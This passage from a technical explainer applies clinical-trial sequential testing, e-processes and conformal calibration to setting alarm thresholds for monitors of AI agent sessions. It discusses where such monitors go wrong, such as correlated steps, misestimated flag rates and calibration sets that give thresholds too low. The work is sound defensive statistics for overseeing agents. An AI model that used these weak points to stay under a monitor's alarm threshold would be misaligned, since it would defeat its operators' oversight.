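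To set the next threshold, the statistician needs only the looks so far. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* shows the steps using the Beta-Blocker dates and a function that spends the 5% at a constant rate over the planned 48 months. The first look came after 11 months, at t = 0.229, so it could use 0.229 × 5% = 1.146%. A normal value falls outside ±2.53 with that probability, so the first threshold is 2.53. The second look came after 16 months, at t = 0.333, when the total allowed was 1.667%. That left 0.52% for this look, and its threshold c had to satisfy

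Pr(|Z(1)| < 2.53 and |Z(2)| ≥ c) = 0.0052.

If time is used as the measure of information, the two z-values have a correlation of √(0.229/0.333) = 0.83, and the solution is c = 2.61. A separate test at 0.52% would need a threshold of 2.79. The joint calculation allows a lower threshold because many of the trials that would cross it by chance at the second look have already crossed the boundary at the first.

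The calculation doesn't depend on future looks, so their number and dates don't have to be fixed in advance. If a look is skipped, its share of the error is available for later looks. In an example from *Spending functions*, skipping the fourth of five looks raises the trial's power from 90% to 90.4%.

A committee could abuse this freedom by adding looks whenever the z-value comes near the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that even more than doubling the frequency of looks after a strong trend has very little effect with the two standard functions. They also cite a worst-case analysis in which deliberately exploiting a spending function could double the error rate, although such attempts largely failed with the common functions. This matters for agents because an operator may well want to check more often when the scores start to look bad.

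### Effects that look larger than they are

The good results that stop a trial early may be partly due to luck. In the five-look Pocock design with 80% power, a trial that stops at the first look must have observed an effect at least 74% larger than the one it was designed to detect. Applied Clinical Trials gives the example of the CHARM trials of candesartan, a heart failure drug. At the fourth interim analysis, the drug had reduced deaths by 24%, enough to meet the stopping criterion. The trials continued, and the final reduction was 9%.

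We can't tell from a single striking case how large the exaggeration usually is, but He and colleagues cite this problem as one reason regulators prefer boundaries that are strict early.

One reply is that looking only at trials that stopped early is misleading. In a Pocock design with two looks, 80% power and a treatment exactly as effective as planned, about 46% of trials stop halfway, and their estimates of the effect are on average 41% too high. The other 54% continue because their first-half results were weaker, and their estimates are on average 18% too low. Across all the trials, estimates are on average about 10% too high. A review that left out the trials that stopped early would therefore underestimate the effect.

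Statisticians can also correct the estimate to allow for the stopping rule. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* calculates a corrected 95% confidence interval for the Beta-Blocker data. On the scale of the z-value expected at the trial's scheduled end, the corrected interval runs from 0.19 to 4.93, so it only just excludes zero, while the ordinary interval runs from 0.94 to 5.24. The observed reduction in deaths was 26.5%, compared with the 21.25% the trial's designers expected.

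The same bias affects agent monitoring. The verifier score that triggers an alarm is on average worse than the session's true state, so an operator who uses such scores to estimate how badly an agent is failing will overestimate the problem.

### Agents without a scheduled end

Calculating the information fraction requires a known total. A trial's protocol states one, though it may be wrong. The designers of the Beta-Blocker trial expected 628 deaths, but a later estimate was about 400. The 318 deaths at the sixth look were 51% of the original total and 80% of the later estimate. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function would have allowed a cumulative type I error probability of 0.33% at that look under the original total and 2.4% under the later estimate.

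No protocol fixes the length of an agent's session, so the operator has to cap the number of steps or tokens. The operator can then use the fraction of the cap used so far as the information fraction. This works as a schedule for spending alpha, but many sessions may finish long before the cap.

Suppose the cap is 100 steps, and a failing agent submits a wrong answer at step 25. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows a false-alarm probability of only 0.0015% by then. A monitor that first checks the data at that step needs a z-value of 4.33 to raise an alarm, so it would almost certainly miss the failure. The Pocock-type function allows 1.79%, over a third of the error budget, so it suits agents with unpredictable session lengths better. Leaving some of the error budget unspent never breaks the false-alarm limit, but it reduces power. Raising the cap after a session has reached it leaves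 no error budget for the extra steps.

Reserving a fixed share of alpha for the final answer in advance is safer than spending whatever is left when the agent submits it. No later look will need the remainder, but the timing of the submission may depend on what the verifier sees. If healthy agents tend to submit just after a messy step, a threshold that is easy to cross at that moment will stop too many of them. The operator could instead spread 4% over the earlier looks and keep 1% for a single test of the final answer, with a threshold set from the final answers of healthy sessions.

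### Scores with an unknown joint distribution

The thresholds in the tables also assume normally distributed z-values that grow by independent increments. Data from new patients meet the independence assumption, but data from an agent's successive steps generally don't. DeMets and Lan note that alpha spending can still work without independence, but the statistician then has to know the correlations between looks and do a harder calculation, or run a simulation. For an agent, the operator would have to estimate the joint distribution of verifier scores from past sessions.

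The effect of a wrong assumption about how looks are correlated depends on the number of looks. Pocock's five-look boundary tests each look at the 1.58% level. If each look's test is valid but the looks are independent, perhaps because the verifier grades only the latest action, the false-alarm rate for the whole session is 7.7% instead of 5%. With twenty looks, each is tested at about the 0.75% level, and the session's false-alarm rate is 14%. If the verifier repeats the same mistake at every look, the session's rate is only 1.6% for five looks, so the boundary is stricter than necessary.

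Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, tested interim boundaries on a statistic that isn't normally distributed, even though the noise in the data is. The statistic is a running sum of squared errors, used to check whether the errors of a fitted physical model look like random noise. In 200 simulated runs with a correct model, a 5% Pocock rule gave false alarms in 3.0% of runs and a 5% O'Brien–Fleming rule in 7.0%. With so few runs, chance could explain both differences from 5%. The result doesn't establish that the boundaries control false alarms for other scores, such as a verifier's.

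### Schedules that hold under any dependence

An operator does not need to estimate these correlations, because the session-level false-alarm rate never exceeds the sum of the rates at the individual looks (the union bound). The operator can therefore choose in advance any levels α₁, α₂, α₃, … that add up to 5%, provided the test at each look k has a false-alarm rate of at most α_k. The abort cascade, a stopping rule for agents, similarly divides an error budget over an agent's rounds.

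Splitting a 5% error rate equally among the looks requires a higher threshold than Pocock's boundary. Five looks at 1% each need a z-value of 2.58 instead of 2.41, and twenty looks at 0.25% each need 3.02 instead of 2.67. Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs*, using simulated cancer trials that tested both overall survival and survival without disease progression. Splitting the error between the two outcomes without using their correlation reduced power. Using the correlation recovered about two thirds of the power lost for overall survival and reduced the number of deaths that had to be observed to reach the target power by about 5%.

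The union bound can work without a cap on the session, because an infinite list of levels can have a finite sum. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so the schedule α_k = 6α/(π²k²) adds up to exactly α. But it spends 94% of the budget in the first ten looks and leaves very little for detecting a failure at look 100. The schedule α_k = 50α/((k + 49)(k + 50)) also adds up to α but spends only half of it by look 50. The schedule α_k = α/k fails because its sum over T looks grows without limit, like α ln T. The table compares the three schedules for α = 5%.

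| Level at look k | Look 1 | Look 10 | Look 100 | Total after 100 looks | Total over all looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6α/(π²k²) | 3.04% | 0.030% | 0.0003% | 4.97% | 5% |
| 50α/((k + 49)(k + 50)) | 0.098% | 0.071% | 0.011% | 3.33% | 5% |
| α/k | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 25.9% | no limit |

The α/k schedule uses the whole 5% at its first look, so later looks push the false-alarm rate above 5% even though their levels keep falling. If the looks were independent, 23% of healthy sessions would trigger a false alarm within 100 looks. Kazlauskaite measured a rate of 8.5% for this rule in the same simulations, much lower than the sum of the levels, because successive looks at a running total share most of their data. That rate is based on only 17 false alarms in 200 runs, so the algebra is stronger evidence against the schedule.

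Sessions that end early leave some of the false-alarm budget unspent here too. If only a fifth of healthy sessions reach look 40, a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate among those sessions uses only 0.02 percentage points of the budget. The operator could test at five times the planned level at that look, as long as the share of healthy sessions reaching it does not rise above a fifth.

For unplanned looks, the main alternative is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that allows stopping at any time. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) compared e-processes with group sequential boundaries in simulated trials. With twenty equally spaced looks, a group sequential boundary detected 86.1% of effective treatments and an e-process detected 72.3%, but the e-process had more power under continuous monitoring.

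## What is proved about tests that allow stopping at any time

Group sequential boundaries depend on a planned end, and the union bound becomes more conservative with every scheduled look. An e-process needs neither a planned end nor a count of looks. Its guarantee comes from an argument about gambling that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, several years before Wald's test, as Sokolova and Sokolov point out. The terms "e-value" and "e-process" are much newer, roughly five years old according to the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values*.

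### A fair bet against the null

A hypothetical bettor thinks a session is failing and starts with $1. Before each step, the bettor stakes all the money on whether the verifier will flag that step. The bet must be fair if the session is healthy, meaning the bettor neither gains nor loses money on average.

The verifier in the earlier example flags 10% of steps in healthy sessions and 30% in failing ones. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 3 after a flag and by 7/9 after a clean step, so three flags in a row turn $1 into $27. In a healthy session, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. In a failing session, it is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7/9 = 1.44, so the expected wealth grows by 44% per step. These multipliers are the factors in Wald's likelihood ratio, so the wealth of a bettor who starts with $1 equals that ratio.

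A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value:

E[M_t | history up to t − 1] = M_{t−1}.

A process is a supermartingale if its expected next value is at most its current one. A test martingale is a martingale under the null hypothesis that starts at 1 and is never negative. The bettor's wealth in a healthy session is a test martingale.

A stopping time is any rule that uses only the data so far to decide whether to stop. "Stop at the third flag" qualifies, but "stop just before the first flag" does not, because it requires knowledge of the future. An e-process is a process that is never negative and satisfies

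E[M_τ] ≤ 1

for every stopping time τ and every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. Every test martingale is an e-process, but the wider class is useful when the null allows several distributions. Suppose the operator knows only that the healthy flag rate is either 5% or 10%. One bettor can bet against the first rate and another against the second. The smaller of their two fortunes is an e-process, because whichever rate is correct, it never exceeds the fortune of the bettor whose bets are fair.

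### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality states that if M is an e-process and the null hypothesis is true, then

Pr(M_t ≥ 1/α at some look t) ≤ α.

To prove it for the bettor with α = 5%, suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches $20. Leaving money alone is also a fair bet, so the expected wealth after n steps is still $1. A bettor who has stopped holds at least $20, and one who has not holds at least nothing. Therefore

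20 × Pr(wealth reached 20 by step n) ≤ 1,

and the probability is at most 1/20. The argument works for every n, so the limit holds for the whole session, however long it runs.

The proof requires that the bettor's wealth never become negative. With unlimited credit, a bettor could double the stake after every loss and almost certainly come out ahead eventually, even though every bet was fair.

The resulting rule is to stop when the evidence, measured by any e-process, reaches 1/α. This generalizes Wald's test without its lower boundary. The threshold is the same at every look, so the operator can skip or add looks, even in response to bad scores, and the limit still holds.

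The operator can also change the bet partway through. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that if one e-process runs up to a stopping time and a second takes over from there, their product is also an e-process. A cheap verifier could monitor the session until the evidence reaches 5, and a more expensive one could then take over and would need to multiply that evidence by only 4 to raise an alarm. The operator can design the second test after seeing the results of the first, provided the second test's bets are fair given everything that has already happened.

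### Steps that depend on one another

Fair bets don't require independent steps. After each step, the bettor multiplies the wealth by

f₁(x | history) / f₀(x | history),

where f₀ is the probability of result x in a healthy session with that history and f₁ is its probability in a failing one. The average multiplier in a healthy session is the sum of f₀ × f₁/f₀ over all possible results, which is the sum of f₁, or 1. Sadhuka and colleagues use this short proof for verifier scores.

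The probabilities have to be correct for the history, however. Suppose flags come in clusters:

| | Healthy session | Failing session | Multiplier for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate after a clean step | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Flag rate after a flag | 55% | 65% | 1.18 |
| Overall flag rate | 10% | 30% | |

With the correct multipliers, three flags at the start raise the wealth to only 4.2, because the second and third add little evidence to the first. An operator who uses the overall rates triples the wealth at each flag and reaches 27. After a flag in a healthy session, this operator's multiplier averages 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 0.778 = 2, whereas a fair bet would average 1. If the first step has a 10% chance of a flag, 8.6% of healthy sessions trigger an alarm by the ninth look, which exceeds the 5% limit for the whole session.

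### When the probabilities are estimates

An operator never knows f₀ exactly, and a small error compounds over a long session. If healthy sessions have flags on 12% of steps instead of 10%, the average multiplier is 1.044, and the expected wealth after 50 steps is 8.8 instead of 1. With an alarm threshold of 20, Ville's argument then shows only that the chance of a false alarm within those 50 steps is at most 8.8/20, or 44%. The actual rate is lower, but it is no longer guaranteed to be at most 5%.

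When Sadhuka and colleagues replayed recorded sessions with estimated ratios, a variant of the 1/α rule exceeded its stated error rate on four of six datasets. Their own method, E-valuator, therefore sets its threshold from past sessions.

Another remedy is to make the bet fair under every plausible set of probabilities. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) study monitors that check whether an agent's environment still matches a model of it. They argue that testing a single model learned from finite data is pointless, because such a model is almost certainly wrong in some detail. In their example, an agent moves along a line of cells, and each intended move should succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip has an expected payoff of at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4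 = 0.995, so the bettor cannot profit on average under any model in that range. If wind raises the success rate of rightward moves to 0.95, the expected payoff on those moves is 1.065, and the bettor's wealth grows on average.

The same approach works for flags. If the operator is sure only that the healthy flag rate never exceeds 12%, the multipliers become 0.3/0.12 = 2.5 and 0.7/0.88 = 0.795. The 5% limit then holds even if the rate varies from step to step below that ceiling, but the average wait for an alarm in a failing session rises from about 19.5 looks to 26, ignoring overshoot. This doesn't solve the clustering problem, because a ceiling that covers a 55% flag rate after a flag would be above the 30% rate assumed for failing sessions, so flags would no longer be evidence of failure.

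### The bet that grows fastest

Many bets are fair, so the bettor needs a way to choose among them. Maximising expected wealth is a poor way to choose. For example, a bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by 10 at a flag and by 0 at a clean step is fair in a healthy session. It triples expected wealth at each step of a failing session, but the first clean step bankrupts the bettor.

Because wealth grows by multiplication, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. The likelihood ratio maximises this average in failing sessions, a property that statisticians call log-optimality. To see why, write the payoffs of any fair bet as q(x)/f₀(x). Fairness means that the values q(x) sum to at most 1. The likelihood ratio's advantage in average log growth is then

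Σ f₁(x) ln[f₁(x)/q(x)],

which is never negative and equals zero only if q = f₁. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* extends the result to whole sessions: at any stopping time, no other e-process has a higher expected log wealth under the alternative.

The benefit depends on guessing the alternative correctly. The table shows bets designed for various failing flag rates when the true rate is 30%.

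| Flag rate the bet assumes | Multiplier, flag | Multiplier, clean step | Average looks to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.889 | 24 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.778 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.556 | 42 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.444 | wealth shrinks in the long run |

In the last row, the bettor is right that the session is failing but loses money by betting too aggressively. None of these choices affects the false-alarm limit. Sokolova and Sokolov found the same pattern in simulated clinical trials. When they raised the share of wealth staked on each pair of patients from 10% to 31% and then to 50%, power rose from 12% to 72% and then fell to 59%. The false-positive rate never exceeded 1.4%, against a limit of 2.5%.

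### Mixtures over unknown alternatives

A bettor who doesn't know how often failing sessions have flags can divide the initial dollar among several bets. The total is still an e-process, because a sum of fair bets is fair. Suppose a third of the dollar goes on each of the assumed rates 20%, 30% and 50%. The total is always at least a third of what the best of the three bets would have earned with the full dollar, so it reaches 20 by the time that full-dollar bet would have reached 60. If the true rate is 30%, dividing the dollar adds at most about seven looks on average. If the true rate is 20%, the divided bet needs at most about 92 looks, compared with 160 for a bettor who put everything on 30%.

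The same idea works with a continuous range of alternatives, where an integral replaces the sum. The weights need not be very accurate. In simulations with normal data, *Always Valid Inference* found that a tenfold error in the spread of the weights lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and a thousandfold error doubled it. Kurečka and colleagues also use a mixture for their monitors, and they prove that on every run its evidence eventually grows at least as fast as that of any single bet it combines.

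A mixture over alternatives doesn't address uncertainty about the null. If the operator has the healthy flag rate wrong, every bet in the mixture is unfair. The mixture also doesn't address failures that start late. Researchers have developed related tools called e-detectors for those.

### Always-valid p-values

Online experiments brought these methods into wide commercial use. *Always Valid Inference*, whose three authors had worked for or advised the experimentation company Optimizely, starts from the observation that users watch their dashboards continuously and stop when a result looks significant. Instead of telling them not to, it changes the number on the dashboard. A sequence of p-values is always valid if, under the null hypothesis,

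Pr(p_T ≤ s) ≤ s

for every stopping time T and every s between 0 and 1. An ordinary p-value satisfies this only for a sample size fixed in advance.

The paper also proves that always-valid p-values and sequential tests can each be constructed from the other. Given a family of tests, one for each α, the p-value at look n is the smallest α whose test would have rejected the null by then. Conversely, stopping when the p-value first falls to α gives a test with error rate at most α. Several people can therefore watch one experiment and each apply their own α. A commercial platform with thousands of clients launched the method in January 2015.

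The usual always-valid p-value from an e-process is 1 divided by the highest wealth reached so far. After three flags, the wealth is 27 and the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. If nine clean steps follow, the wealth falls to 2.8, but the p-value stays at 0.037. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* warns that such p-values can exaggerate the evidence and compares using them to judging a company by the most it was ever worth. An operator who lets a session continue after an alarm should therefore watch the current wealth.

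### The price of stopping at any time

A test that allows unlimited looks at the data requires more evidence than one that allows a single look. In the textbook's coin example, a single test after 280 tosses can distinguish a fair coin from one with a 60% chance of heads, with both error rates at 5%. This test rejects the fair coin whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds about 0.96, which includes some results that slightly favour the fair coin, while the anytime-valid test rejects it only when the ratio reaches 20.

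Sokolova and Sokolov compared an e-process with group sequential designs. In their main simulation, 30% of control patients and 45% of treated patients respond, each group has at most 200 patients, and the false-positive limit is 2.5%, so the e-process has to reach 40. With twenty looks, the e-process was about 14 percentage points less likely than the group sequential design to detect the treatment's effect, although the two needed almost the same average number of patients per group, 139 and 140.

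The gap depends mostly on the size of the effect. These figures come from their wider set of simulations, also with at most 200 patients per group:

| Response rates | Looks | Power, e-process | Power, group sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 5 | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| 10% and 30% | 20 | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 30% and 45% | 5 | 68.5% | 86.4% |
| 30% and 45% | 20 | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% and 40% | 5 | 26.2% | 54.7% |
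| 30% and 40% | 20 | 29.2% | 53.3% |

An obvious failure costs little to detect with an e-process, but a subtle one in a short session may escape.

The paper also reports that checking after every pair of patients reverses the result, with 75% power for the e-process and 10% for the group sequential boundary. This comparison is unreliable, partly because the recalibrated boundary had a false-positive rate of 4.3%, well above its 2.5% target. For normally distributed data, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary with continuous checks needs a final z-value of only 2.24, compared with 2.15 in the paper's twenty-look design, so checking more often should reduce power only slightly. The drop to 10% probably comes from calculating z-values after the first few patients, when the normal approximation fails.

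Part of the e-process's loss comes from not using its full error budget. Its false-positive rate with twenty looks was 1.2%, less than half the limit, because Ville's inequality also allows for looks after patient 200, which never happen. A randomised version of the inequality, which Sadhuka and colleagues tested against their own method, recovers some of this loss. It keeps the threshold at 1/α until the last look, then replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1/α. With α = 5%, a session that ends with a wealth of 10 has a 50% chance of an alarm. The limit still holds because the chance of an alarm at the end is at most 5% of the final wealth, and the expected final wealth is at most 1. For an agent, this alarm comes too late to save any computing, though it could prompt someone to review the output. Users may also object to a verdict that depends on a random draw.

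An e-process can have as much power as a group sequential test. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that every sequential test with error limit α is equivalent to some e-process with a threshold of 1/α. For Pocock's boundary, that e-process equals 0 until the boundary is crossed and 1/α from then on. When an e-process does have less power, the difference comes from the choice of bet. An operator who knows the number of looks and the joint distribution of the scores can bet everything on the planned looks, while one who doesn't has to keep money in reserve.

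### Why many Bayesians ignore the stopping rule

A Bayesian starts with prior odds that the session is failing and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. If 20% of sessions fail, the prior odds are 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 27 raises them to 6.75, a probability of 87%. The result is the same whether the operator planned three looks or stopped on impulse after the third flag.

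The reason is that a decision to continue or stop that depends only on the data so far has the same probability under both hypotheses, so it cancels from the ratio. The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage defended this view in 1963. James Berger and Robert Wolpert later defended the broader likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data. The argument covers only the operator's decisions. If failing agents tend to submit early, an agent's early submission is evidence, and its probability belongs in the ratio.

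The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported the Bayesian position with simulations. He stopped each simulated experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations, and the posterior odds still matched how often each hypothesis had produced the data. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeated and extended his simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*.

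Frequentists object that this accuracy is an average over the prior. It measures the share of alarms that are correct, not the share of healthy sessions that trigger one. Suppose an operator stops a session when the posterior probability of failure reaches 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If 20% of sessions fail, the likelihood ratio must reach 76. If 80% fail, it only has to reach 4.75, so many more healthy sessions may be stopped. A Bayesian can reply that this is sensible when most sessions are failing. A user with a healthy session may still want a limit on false alarms that doesn't depend on how often other sessions fail.

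The two sides agree when each hypothesis fully specifies the probabilities. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches k in a healthy session is then at most 1/k. De Heide and Grünwald report that Edwards and colleagues noted this in 1963 in different terms. In the example, the false-alarm rate is at most 1.3% if 20% of sessions fail and at most 21% if 80% do. The limit also holds if the Bayesian puts a prior on the flag rate in failing sessions, because averaging over that prior is the same calculation as a mixture of bets. A poor choice of that prior reduces the test's power but cannot push the false-alarm rate above the limit.

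Not every Bayesian rule has this protection. In their clinical-trial simulations, Sokolova and Sokolov stopped a trial when the posterior probability that the treatment was better exceeded 97.5%. With twenty looks at the data, 13.5% of trials of a useless treatment stopped this way. The 1/k limit did not apply because the prior gave zero probability to the two treatments being exactly equal. To keep false positives within 2.5%, they had to raise the threshold to about 99.8%, which left 68.8% power, slightly less than the e-process had.

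Other Bayesian stopping rules don't aim to limit false alarms. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing a language model when the uncertainty interval around its score is narrow enough. Across nine settings, it removed 57–97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. The rule is useful for estimating a score, but a narrow interval is no guarantee against wrongly stopping a healthy session.

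### When default priors lose the protection

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) distinguishes three things people mean when they say that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping: the result doesn't depend on the stopping rule, the posterior odds remain accurate, and the false-positive rate stays within its limit. A Bayes factor, which generalises the likelihood ratio by averaging over priors, can have one of these properties without the others.

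The false-positive limit can fail when the null hypothesis contains an unknown quantity. Suppose the healthy flag rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, depending on the customer. A Bayes factor averages these to 10% for the first step and triples if that step is flagged. For a customer whose true rate is 15%, the average multiplier at that step is 1.11, which is above 1, so the bet is unfair. The 1/k limit still holds on average over the two kinds of customer, but it can fail for one of them. De Heide and Grünwald identify an exception for certain unknowns, such as the standard deviation in a Bayesian t-test, if they appear in both hypotheses and have a particular prior. The exception doesn't cover a flag rate, which has no such prior.

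Posterior odds can also be inaccurate when the prior is a convenient default instead of a real belief. De Heide and Grünwald simulated a test of whether a fertiliser changes the average height of wheat from 1 metre, using a standard default prior for the effect. They fixed the true average at 1.3 metres instead of drawing it from the prior. The stated odds were only slightly off with a fixed sample size, but were on average significantly too high when sampling stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at the maximum sample size.

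Few people who use default priors seem to believe them literally. Jeffreys' prior, a common prior for a coin's chance of heads, makes values near 0 or 1 much more probable than values near one half. Anyone who believed it should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if the chance of heads is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 and loses 100 cents if it is between 0.49 and 0.51. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who use the prior for testing, and most refused.

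Some default priors depend on the design of the experiment. A popular prior for regression changes as the researcher adds observations, so it is unclear which version to use when the sample size is not fixed. Jeffreys' prior for a coin's probability of heads changes with the stopping rule, so the stopping rule affects the inferences of a Bayesian who uses it.

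## What calibration on past sessions guarantees

If an operator can't be sure that an e-process's bets are fair, they can instead set the alarm threshold from past sessions with known outcomes, called calibration sessions. They don't need a formula for how the verifier behaves.

### The highest score in each session

The method works with any alarm score that rises with suspicion, such as an estimated likelihood ratio or 1 minus a verifier's grade. The operator replays healthy past sessions, records the highest alarm score each one reached at any look, and sets the threshold near the top of those scores. In the auth.ts example, grades of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 become alarm scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, so the operator records 0.7 for that session.

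A session triggers at least one alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The session-level false-alarm rate is therefore the probability that this one score is too high, and it needs no separate correction for the number of checks. The steps can depend on each other in any way, because each maximum recorded from a real session already reflects that dependence.

Suppose the operator has 99 healthy sessions and uses the fifth-highest maximum as the threshold. A new healthy session of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. With n sessions, the threshold is the k-th lowest maximum, where

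k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If k is larger than n, none of the recorded maxima is high enough and the monitor can't raise alarms. At α = 5%, the method therefore needs at least 19 sessions.

Statisticians call this split conformal calibration. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to set alarm thresholds on four agent benchmarks, allowing a 10% false-alarm rate. The argument requires the sessions to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, points out that only whole runs have to meet this condition, not the steps within a run.

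### Separate thresholds for each look

An operator could instead split α equally among the T looks, as the union bound allows, and calibrate a threshold for each. Each look then has an error allowance of only α/T, so calibrating its threshold takes more data. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method needs at least T/α − 1 healthy sessions. At α = 5%, that is 359 sessions for 18 looks and 1,999 for 100 looks, while a single threshold on the maximum across looks needs 19 in both cases.

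Jing and colleagues compared the two methods on an image generator that builds a picture in 18 steps. Their monitor is meant to detect early when the picture will copy a training image. With 383 calibration runs and a 5% limit, separate thresholds gave false alarms in 1.7% and 2.1% of runs for two scores, while a threshold on the maximum gave 5.0% and 4.4%. Both methods caught over 99% of the copies, but the threshold on the maximum caught them earlier, and much earlier with one of the scores. The separate thresholds left part of the limit unused, as the union bound does whenever neighbouring looks tend to give the same result.

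Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a single threshold has a weakness, because the score may depend systematically on the step. If agents always score badly while reading files, the threshold has to be high for the whole session. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes a threshold that varies by step but needs only one calibration value per run. The method takes the average μ_t and a measure of spread σ_t of successful runs' scores at step t. For each run, it records the largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t, where s_t is the run's score at step t. The threshold is μ_t + qσ_t, where q is a high quantile of these values.

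*Foresight* computes the averages and the quantile from the same runs. The ranking argument strictly requires separate runs for each, because the calibration runs helped determine the averages and a new run did not.

### Control on average and control with high probability

The 5% limit from the ranking argument is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. An operator who happens to collect 19 unusually smooth sessions gets a threshold that is too low for every session that follows. If no two maxima tie, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for 38% of 19-session calibration sets and exceeds 10% for 14% of them. Most operators will calibrate once and use the threshold for thousands of sessions, so the average gives them little assurance about their own false-alarm rate.

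Sadhuka and colleagues use a stronger guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). It has two parameters: α is the limit on the false-alarm rate, and δ is the permitted probability that the calibration set is misleading and the rate exceeds α. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use one part of the past sessions to build the alarm score and keep the rest for the threshold.
2. From the rest, take the n healthy sessions and sort their maxima from lowest to highest.
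3. Find the smallest k for which Pr(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ. Here Bin(n, 1 − α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α.
4. Use the k-th lowest maximum as the threshold. If no k qualifies, never raise an alarm.

To see why this works, let q be the lowest threshold that would keep the false-alarm rate within α. The chosen threshold is too low only if at least k of the n maxima fall below q. Each maximum falls below q with probability at most 1 − α, so the binomial probability in step 3 limits the chance of choosing a threshold that is too low to δ.

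The table compares the two kinds of control for α = δ = 5%, again assuming no ties.

| Healthy sessions | Threshold, control on average | Actual rate exceeded in 5% of calibration sets | PAC threshold | Average false-alarm rate with PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | highest maximum | 14.6% | none | 0% |
| 59 | 3rd highest | 10.3% | highest maximum | 1.7% |
| 99 | 5th highest | 9.0% | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
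| 399 | 20th highest | 6.9% | 13th highest | 3.3% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 6.2% | 39th highest | 3.9% |

The PAC threshold is higher, so it catches fewer failing sessions, but the difference shrinks as the data grow.

The two parameters also limit the overall false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets. With probability at least 1 − δ the rate is at most α, and otherwise it is at most 1, so the overall rate is at most α + δ. To keep it within 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which requires at least 116 healthy sessions. With exactly 116 sessions, the PAC threshold is the highest maximum, and the overall rate is at most 0.9%, which is much stricter than the 5% target. An operator who needs to control only the average can use the fifth-highest maximum, which gives at most 4.3%.

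### Missed failures and other losses

Conformal risk control extends the ranking argument to other kinds of error. For false alarms, it picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

[n/(n + 1)] × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R is the share of healthy calibration sessions that trigger an alarm. With 99 sessions and four alarms, the left side is exactly 5%, the same result as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the general theorem, too, limits an average over both the calibration data and the new case.

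Upper-confidence-bound control, the high-probability counterpart, replaces the left side with a bound that the true rate exceeds with probability at most δ. Schirmer and colleagues suggest it when a single safety violation would have serious consequences and calibration data are plentiful.

Both methods can instead limit missed failures, but then they don't limit false alarms. The operator calibrates on failing sessions and picks the least sensitive threshold that still catches enough of them.

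A joint certificate limits both false alarms and missed or late alarms. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for alarm thresholds for robots that meet two targets at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The false-alarm rate must be at most α, and the monitor must raise an alarm by the time the failure begins in at least a share β of failing runs. If healthy and failing runs have scores that are too similar, no threshold can meet both targets, and the operator can find this out before deployment. The method requires someone to label when each past failure began.

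Conformal risk control also requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. False alarms can only fall and missed failures can only rise, so either can serve as the loss on its own. The net cost of stopping can move in both directions, because a higher threshold stops fewer healthy sessions but lets failing ones run longer. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. An operator therefore can't simply replace false alarms with net dollar cost in the formula.

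### How many healthy sessions a guarantee needs

A PAC threshold exists only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

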